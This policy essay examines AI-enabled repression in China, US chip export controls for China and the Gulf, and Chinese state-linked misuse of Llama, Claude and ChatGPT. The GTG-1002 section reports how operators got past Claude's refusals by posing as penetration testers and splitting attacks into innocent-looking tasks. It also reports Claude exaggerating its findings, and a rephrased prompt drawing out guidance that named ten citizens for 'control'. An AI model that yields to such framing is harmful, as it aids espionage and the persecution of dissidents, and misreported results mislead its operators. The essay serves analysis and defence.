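Repression in China is much older than AI. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI does not create authoritarian practices but can make them cheaper and extend their reach. This is still a substantial change, because Mao-era controls kept nearly everyone in place, which would not work in a modern economy. The IJOP lets the authorities restrict some people tightly while most workers remain free to travel to their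 jobs.

Data and staff probably mattered more in Xinjiang than the quality of any model. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to regularly visit and watch residents. A government without such a workforce, or without reliable identity records, would gain much less from the same software. This fits the finding that face recognition reduced unrest more when the police also had more cameras.

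The officials who ran the system were also a weakness. One told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led to random arrests, including of drunkards and "people who are lazy". Later, officials had too many cases to check properly. They would suggest a harmless answer to the person they were supposed to investigate and enter it in the app. The official thought they did this out of tiredness or conscience. China's leaders were therefore receiving false information from a system meant to identify who was loyal. This may have made real opponents harder to find, but it did not protect the people arrested to fill a quota.

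Democracies use similar tools. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live face recognition, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, including those vans, the IJOP and a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of regime. In both, for instance, gaps in the law left misuse undeterred, and staff ignored procedures meant to keep humans in control. Because they chose systems with enough public documentation, their comparison shows that these problems occur in both kinds of state but not how common they are in either.

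The export data show a difference in how governments behave. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI after unrest, and there was no clear sign that their elections got worse when they bought it. A likely reason is that courts, journalists and opposition parties limit what these governments can do. A restriction based only on the product would treat a British police force and the Xinjiang authorities alike, so restrictions would also need to depend on who is buying and what limits the buyer faces.

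### What language models could add

The data on Chinese police purchases and exports end by 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, and none of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared is a language model. They mention content-moderation software as a way to censor on a large scale and emphasise how much AI can reduce the labour of surveillance, but they do not measure what language models contribute to either. For now, the best guide is which parts of existing censorship and surveillance work language models could do better.

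Censorship is one use for language models. A filter that blocks a list of words also removes harmless posts, and people get around it by inventing code words. A language model can assess a whole sentence in context, so it can catch a sarcastic remark or an allusion that contains no banned word. Censors can also change the model's instructions in plain language when a new topic becomes sensitive.

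Language models would also allow the police to read far more private speech. Suppose each of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang sent 40 messages a day and an official needed five seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take about 90,000 people working eight hours a day. With a language model, the police could scan every message and read only those it flagged as important.

The third task is analysing personal records. The designers of the IJOP had to decide in advance which behaviour would trigger an investigation. A language model could read interview notes, travel records and phone logs together and point out connections that no rule covered. This resembles the use that Amodei refused to support in the United States. Some of the connections would be wrong, and if the model wrongly flagged only 1% of 13 million people, it would put 130,000 at risk of detention.

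The greatest danger may be that the police would need fewer people to cooperate. A government that can do without thousands of minor officials doesn't have to worry about how many of them secretly disapprove. In Xinjiang, tired or reluctant officials spared some residents by filling in forms dishonestly. An AI agent could phone a suspect, compare the answers with location data and write the report. It would not get tired, and its makers could train it not to refuse. In 2019, Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might automate more of the data collection.

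### What a restriction on frontier models could still withhold

A restriction on frontier models (the most capable ones) comes too late to affect face recognition, because Chinese companies make the software themselves and had sold it to dozens of countries by 2021.

It would probably also do little to prevent censorship or the sorting of messages. These tasks consist of many short judgements, and the police can tolerate mistakes in most of them, so an older or smaller open-weight model is often good enough.

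The restriction would make more difference to long investigations in which an AI agent searches many databases, follows up contradictions and decides what to check next. Agents fail most on long tasks, so the strongest models should have a clearer advantage here. They may also be better at Uyghur and other languages with little training data, though confirming this would require testing them against Chinese open-weight models. But if open models stay as close behind the strongest models as they are now, the restriction would cause a delay of only months.

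Restrictions on equipment might do more against a system like the one in Xinjiang. The American company Thermo Fisher supplied the region's police with some of the machines they used to analyse residents' DNA. In February 2019 it announced that it would stop selling and servicing such equipment there. Unlike a downloaded model, these machines need maintenance, so the company could still hinder the police after a sale by refusing service.

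## American AI chips for China and the Gulf monarchies

The United States refuses to sell its best AI chips to China, but since 2025 it has agreed to sell them in large numbers to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. V-Dem classes all three countries as closed autocracies. The Gulf sales may therefore give authoritarian rulers a capability that Washington cannot take back.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than software

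Unlike a model's weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, chips have to be made, shipped and installed. Officials can therefore count them at a border, and buyers can't get more by copying the ones they have. Very few companies make the best chips. Nvidia supplies almost all the advanced chips going to the UAE, and no rival matches its Blackwell generation for training, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). AMD and Qualcomm, two other American chip companies, need the same government approvals as Nvidia.

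An actor needs chips both to train a model and to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that publishing a model that needs a lot of computing power helps an actor only once it has that power. When an actor makes several preparations in parallel, the slowest one determines when it is ready. An army that can download a model in a day but needs a year to assemble the chips for it has to wait a year to use it.

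The wait is much shorter if a small model can do the job. In the earlier example, 13 million people in Xinjiang each send 40 messages a day. If a message averages 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and one chip running a small model reads 10,000 tokens a second, about 30 chips could read every message. Controls that ration chips by the thousand can hinder a state that wants to train a leading model or run one for millions of users, but they can't stop a police force from getting 30 chips.

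### The first controls on China

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking, according to the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded with chips adapted to the new limits, such as the H800.

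A year later, BIS tightened the rules and began to require licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted to use the chips. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, Wise (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to handle large models. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the December rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

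The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Chipmakers and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration also said it would write a new rule, which took a year and a half.

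### Why the rule on weights exempted published ones

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, under a category called 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. Three exemptions narrowed it:

- Weights that a developer had published needed no licence.
- Closed weights needed no licence if the model was weaker than the best open-weight model.
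- Models made by a modest amount of further training on published weights needed no licence.

BIS argued that the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when they could download a stronger one.

The second point is sensible, but the exemptions let the developer decide whether the control applied. An American company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to post them online, where the same laboratory could have downloaded them. Each release of a stronger open model would also have exempted more closed models from the rule.

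The control could still have been useful against a company that quietly sold its weights abroad or stored them carelessly. A ban on publication would have gone much further and would probably have failed in court, because American judges have treated computer code as speech.

The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 removed export classification 4E091, so the United States no longer requires a special licence to export any model's weights. American export policy therefore relies on restricting chips to slow Chinese AI, although, as NTIA warned, people can use a finished open-weight model without training one themselves.

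### Both governments held up the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now reviews them case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions:

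- **Performance:** The chip must score below 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, and its memory must transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- **Quantity:** Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay American orders.
- **Users:** The seller must certify that the sale does not breach existing bans on military and other prohibited users. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
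- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment.

The government also collects a 25% tariff, because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

These conditions protect American customers better than they limit China, because half of the American total can still be very large. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on the similar H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. If 600,000 H200s worked together with no loss of efficiency, they could do that much computing in about two days.

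The chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let most of them into the mainland. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries negligible. The first H200s reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

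Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, thinks China had largely refused the chips even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

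For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government limited China's supply of H200s more tightly than the U.S. government did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The small number of chips delivered by then is therefore poor evidence that the American conditions were strict.

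### Renting chips in Malaysia

A Chinese company can also use a chip without owning it. After the 2023 rules, data centres in South-East Asia bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese companies over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the world's top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than would be expected from their economies. The chips could still be counted at the border, but that did not show who was using them.

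BIS released a rule restricting remote access to American AI chips abroad on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows it will exceed the limit. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

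The limit stops some training projects but not others. With 750 H100s, Meta would have needed more than four and a half years to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the Chinese company DeepSeek, also in 2024, reported using only about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model. At that rate, 750 chips would finish the job in about five months. A company could not easily get around the limit by splitting a project between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a single network.

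The rule has other parts that make evasion harder:

- Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. BIS considers smuggling from these countries more likely than usual.
- The data-centre limit also covers a non-Chinese customer who rents the chips in order to train or provide models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
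- Chip factories and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front.

An exemption covers computing power used only to recommend products or content on shopping sites and social media. This seems reasonable for shopping, but the same kind of system determines which news and videos people see, so a government that controls the company could use it for propaganda.

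BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered companies that bought chips mainly to rent them to Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. If BIS meant the rule to cover these companies in 2023, it waited three years to say so clearly while the rental business grew.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. This range roughly indicates how much business depended on these markets, and it is several times what Nvidia would earn in a year from licensed sales to China at the autumn's rate. Some of the demand came from non-Chinese customers in the five countries, whom the rule also affects. Kress expected no loss of total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If so, the burden falls mostly on data centres in South-East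 Asia and on companies that now have to investigate their customers' owners. Israeli chip designers also bear some of it, because they cannot qualify for automatic authorisation.

In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that China, which has drafted controls on exporting its own AI models, threatened countermeasures over US curbs on AI chips.

### Smuggling

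Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China, because smuggled chips don't appear in customs records. The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed may have diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

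The Megaspeed case shows how smuggling and renting overlap. A data centre that rents chips to Chinese companies has a legitimate reason to import thousands of them, and an inspector who visits once can't tell whether they will all still be there next month. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. This should help, because a centre that has shipped half its chips to China will use noticeably less electricity than the chips it imported would need.

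Smuggling is also less useful for training than for smaller jobs, such as those of a police force that needs 30 chips. A large training project needs thousands of matching chips, fast connections between them and regular replacements, which are hard to supply by smuggling.

### Do the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency?

Huang argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, which can spend the money on designing better chips. Eventually, China would no longer need American chips, and the United States would have lost both the sales and the leverage.

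James gives this argument some support. By the time the first H200s arrived in August, Chinese chips had already taken over the domestic market. Kessler argued similarly in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

But later events also undermine Huang's argument. When the United States allowed the sales, China blocked most of them so that its companies would buy Chinese chips. The Chinese government evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are available. It made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, seven years before the first broad controls, and lifting the controls now would not reverse that policy.

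Chinese companies also behave as though domestic chips are either not good enough or too scarce. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but Chinese customers still spent billions on chips of its generation in one quarter. They also rented foreign chips. Domestic suppliers can gain market share just because their main competitor has left, so market share is a poor measure of how many chips they make or how good those chips are. According to the estimate in Mint, China still had far less AI computing power than the United States at the start of 2026.

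A US ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but controls on memory and manufacturing equipment make it harder for them to serve those customers. Banning the chips but allowing the equipment would come close to what Huang fears, and the December 2024 rules tried to avoid that mistake.

The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips and reduced the computing power that Chinese companies have today. Which effect matters more depends on the time frame. If Amodei is right that the most dangerous years are about to begin, a delay now is more valuable than a share of the Chinese market in 2035. In a military rivalry that lasts for decades, the lost leverage would matter more.

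### What the Emirates and Saudi Arabia may buy

Trump took the opposite approach in the Gulf. The United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE in May 2025 and reached an agreement with Saudi Arabia in November. That year it also allowed a state-backed company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the United States has never agreed to sell to China.

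| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main buyer | G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Humain, backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund |
| Approved in 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Legal position | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | A licence that Washington can revoke for a given product or user |
| Other favoured buyers | Government agencies and eight American companies | None named in the July 2026 rule |
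| Links to China | G42 has given up its ties with Huawei, but state funds still invest in China | Huawei has run a cloud service there since 2023 |

The UAE's advantage comes from a BIS rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that moved the country into a group of close American partners on 10 July 2026. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, may now bring chips there without a licence. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to keep their status. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications that involve MGX, a UAE-backed AI investment company.

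It is not publicly clear how many of the chips have arrived, but data-centre construction gives some idea of the plans. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned. One of the largest projects is Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

### Who could cut off a user?

The security conditions in the July rule are mostly meant to keep chips from China and other third parties. Everyone who receives or uses the chips under the exemption must be on an approved list, and any other Emirati company still needs a licence. BIS keeps an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. The exemption does not override American rules on how buyers use the chips, so the November limit on renting to Chinese companies should cover G42 too.

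The conditions do much less to limit what the Emirati government itself does. Its agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can now import advanced AI chips without a licence. Under related provisions they can also obtain items American law classes as "crime control", which covers police and detection equipment. The reasons BIS gave for trusting the UAE included its help against Iran, its trade with the United States, more than $1 trillion of investment there and its record on export controls, but not how the government treats its own residents.

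For the distribution argument, the most important fact about a data centre is who runs it. An American company that operates one in Abu Dhabi can monitor its customers and cut them off, and the US government can order it to do so. This resembles a hosted model, except that the Emirati police could enter the building. G42 and Core42 can also monitor their customers, but they are unlikely to refuse the government that backs them. If a ministry has its own chips, it can run a downloaded open-weight model with no outside operator to monitor it or cut it off. The US government can then only refuse to supply more chips or withdraw technical help.

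### Dependence or lasting capacity?

The case for the sales is that if the Gulf states could not buy American chips, they might build their AI industry with Huawei, and Washington would have no say in how they used it. G42's break with Huawei suggests that the prospect of better chips can change a company's behaviour. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the American companies that build large data centres. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to stay on good terms with the seller.

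Soliman also expects the Gulf to gain autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep", with the help of open-source models, cheap energy and its own capital. He means this as praise, but critics can use it as an argument against the sales. A monarchy that already has 35,000 chips will still have them after a quarrel with Washington. They will fall behind the newest chips, but surveillance doesn't require those, and 35,000 is more than a thousand times the number needed in the Xinjiang example. The dependence constrains domestic repression, the subject of the distribution argument, less than it constrains the training of leading models.

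American leverage also depends on whether Washington is willing to use it. The requirement that G42 become an American company is 17 words long, and export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had no idea how seriously to take it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). The company might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. June Park, a political economist who studies the agreements, expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring as long as the United States sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

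The United States and the UAE depend on each other. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, hosts American troops and has been an ally in the war with Iran. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An American president who threatened to stop selling chips to the UAE would risk losing some of this investment and military cooperation.

Trump's family also has a financial interest in the relationship. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. Democratic legislators have questioned whether the money influenced the approvals. Nothing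 in the public record proves that it did, but the suspicion makes it harder to believe the approvals were based on security alone.

The war has also made the sales riskier, because Iran can destroy chips in the Gulf more easily than chips in Texas. In March, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military intelligence. Chips in the Gulf are also easier for a Gulf government to seize if relations with the United States collapse.

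The United States could get most of the benefits of the sales with less danger if American companies owned and ran the large data centres, as some already plan to, and government agencies had to rent computing power from them or apply for a licence for each purchase. The operator could then see when a police ministry was running an unusually large job. Governments could still use small models for repression, and some in the Gulf might refuse the terms and turn to Huawei. But the Gulf governments want to keep Nvidia's chips, which gives the United States a chance to ask for these terms. The April 2027 deadline applies only to G42 and Core42, not to the ministries.

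## Chinese state-linked users of Llama and of Claude

People linked to the Chinese state have used American AI both as downloaded models and as hosted ones. Two of the cases are linked to the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 2024, news outlets reported that its researchers had built a chatbot on Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. By August 2026, Anthropic had banned a Claude user whom it linked to the academy.

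### ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama

Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six researchers had fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They came from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. The resulting chatbot, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

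Accounts differ on which Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters (also called weights). *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) names the same model. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* gives only "Llama-13B". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) mentions Llama 2 but cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the first Llama. Either way, the model was well behind the best ones by the time the story broke.

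The claim about ChatBIT's performance is weaker than it sounds. ChatBIT reportedly beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but Pomfret and Pang note that its makers did not define performance. According to Cheung, the rival was Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on Llama, and the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna. ChatBIT beat it on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to use military wording, so it can score higher without being any better at analysis. The researchers also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong.

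Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is slightly unfair, because fine-tuning an already trained model like Llama takes far less data than training one from scratch. But 100,000 dialogues are more likely to teach a model the vocabulary of military questions than good military judgement.

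There is no public evidence that any PLA unit used ChatBIT, but the PLA would have reasons to keep a useful intelligence tool secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that none did. According to Cheung, ChatBIT's developers considered it ready for military question-answering and operational support, though developers usually judge their own products favorably.

Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Cheung reports that this raised the score in a simulation by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama for simulated troops in training exercises. Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying how such models could summarise reports and classify incidents.

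All of these are research projects, but they show why downloadable weights appeal to an army. Cheung says researchers adapting Llama had built training data from classified documents. Uploading such documents to an American company's servers would be a serious risk.

Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage. The company said any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but Pomfret and Pang point out that it had few ways to enforce its terms. Nover, in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, adds that Meta claimed to have taken unspecified action against the developers. However, Meta could not take back the weights it had released. Acen reports that in the same month Meta began allowing US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama. Until then, its ban had probably restrained the American military more than the Chinese military, because the American military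 has to honour contracts with American companies.

Meta also said the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. This argument about marginal risk is fairly good for ChatBIT, since nobody has shown that the chatbot gave the PLA anything it lacked. It would be a poor argument for releasing a model with no Chinese equivalent.

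### Which models do Chinese soldiers and police use now?

Chinese state users no longer need American weights. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that China's strategy for "cyber special operations", its term for covert online campaigns, emphasises Chinese open-weight models that officials run on their own machines.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A user probably affiliated with the PLA gave Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force used DeepSeek, as did a computer specialist handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

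Anthropic says it knows about these users because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their requests to Claude. If that is true, the users thought they were using a Chinese model while an American company received their data.

These cases are too few to show which model the PLA uses most. Cheung describes Aiwu, a Chinese military model for use in the field, which its developers designed to run on crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

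### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

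The human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tested them and sorted through stolen data. The operators approved major steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

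Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity it could see on Claude. It could not see how long the group spent preparing the campaign or building the software that directed Claude. The estimate therefore shows that the group had automated most of the routine work, but not that Claude could have run the campaign with a tenth of the usual staff.

Claude also claimed to have found passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Amodei cites this kind of unreliability as a reason to keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons. Such errors matter much less in espionage, where a failed password wastes a few minutes, so a model can be useful to spies long before it is reliable enough for those weapons.

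To get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, the operators pretended to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign because it went on for so long. The company spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities.

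China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. A denial is to be expected from an accused government, but the complaint about evidence has some basis. Anthropic's 13-page account names no victims, provides no technical traces that other investigators could look for, and does not explain why the company blames the Chinese state. Anthropic published such traces for several groups in its 2026 report, so it can sometimes disclose more.

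It is still likely that somebody used Claude in this way, because Anthropic has the records and the episode reflected badly on its safeguards. Readers have to take the link to the Chinese state largely on trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI and its report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see the campaign and interrupt it. But the group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so it could connect the same software to a good enough open-weight model without a provider watching. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

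### Targeting software and police reports written with Claude

The user whom Anthropic linked to the Academy of Military Sciences got much more practical help from Claude than a chatbot for military questions would provide. Anthropic says this person used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

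The software went through 12 versions. Anthropic does not say how many of those versions it had seen before it banned the accounts, or whether the finished software works. Still, a model that can write and revise specialised software is more useful to a military researcher than one that can explain what the US Army Research Laboratory does.

In another case, a China-based user who claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer had Claude help write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thinks the intended buyer was the Chinese navy.

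Police and state security users mostly wanted help with paperwork. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual on doing this with AI. Another user, probably one person, compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, which Anthropic considers work that would normally take a team of analysts.

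These cases give concrete examples of what language models add to repression, which the research on Chinese face recognition could not measure. They don't show how many people the police acted against as a result. In one operation, a Chinese speaker used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters there. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, so the operator did not need to know the language. The operator looked for people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could threaten them.

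Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, but its safeguards were inconsistent. It refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. When the user tried a different prompt, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In other sessions, it helped with similar work without any intervention. These admissions make Anthropic's report somewhat more credible, since a company writing an advertisement would have left them out.

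### ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's reports describe similar users. In February 2025 the company disclosed a China-linked operation that had used AI models to build a tool for monitoring social media posts in Western countries and reporting on them to Chinese security services, according to the Washington Examiner. OpenAI also says that Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system that would track the travel of people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

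A year later, OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. But according to CyberScoop, the same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations, and those reports revealed a worldwide campaign to harass and silence China's critics. OpenAI's chief investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that these operations were large and sustained, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

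OpenAI therefore learned far more from the reports than it prevented by refusing to help with the plan. The user could also turn to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that a Chinese influence operator sometimes relied on more than one.

In June 2026, OpenAI described two more groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. One group, posing as ordinary Americans, wrote posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused.

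The other group asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. This probably gave the users little they could not have found elsewhere.

OpenAI had a stake in this case, because the campaigns criticised data centres that its business needs, and related accounts attacked the company itself. Many Americans sincerely object to the electricity costs, and OpenAI accepts that the debate is legitimate. It also reports that most of the posts got little or no visible response, which helps show how much influence the operators gained from using ChatGPT.

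### Why regional bans leak

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, and Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran. Users get around these bans with VPNs, which hide a person's location, or through resellers that set up accounts elsewhere. Some resellers use false identities, stolen payment cards or access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

A ban therefore does not keep out a determined state, but it lets the provider close an account without proving that its user meant harm. This is valuable for dual-use work, where a request may look innocent. For example, Anthropic cited its regional policy when it banned the user behind the anti-torpedo proposal.

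In May 2026, Anthropic shut down a service that had given researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude, including for work on making a virus more transmissible. Its operator regained access within days. The service also used models with looser safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse.

Resellers also make monitoring harder. One relay account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to separate their activities before it could judge any of them. A regional ban may sometimes push users to resellers, which leaves the provider knowing less about them than about ordinary customers. Anthropic now requires the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

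The bans also affect people doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Giving these researchers access would let Anthropic see their work more clearly, but it would also help military researchers pose as civilians.

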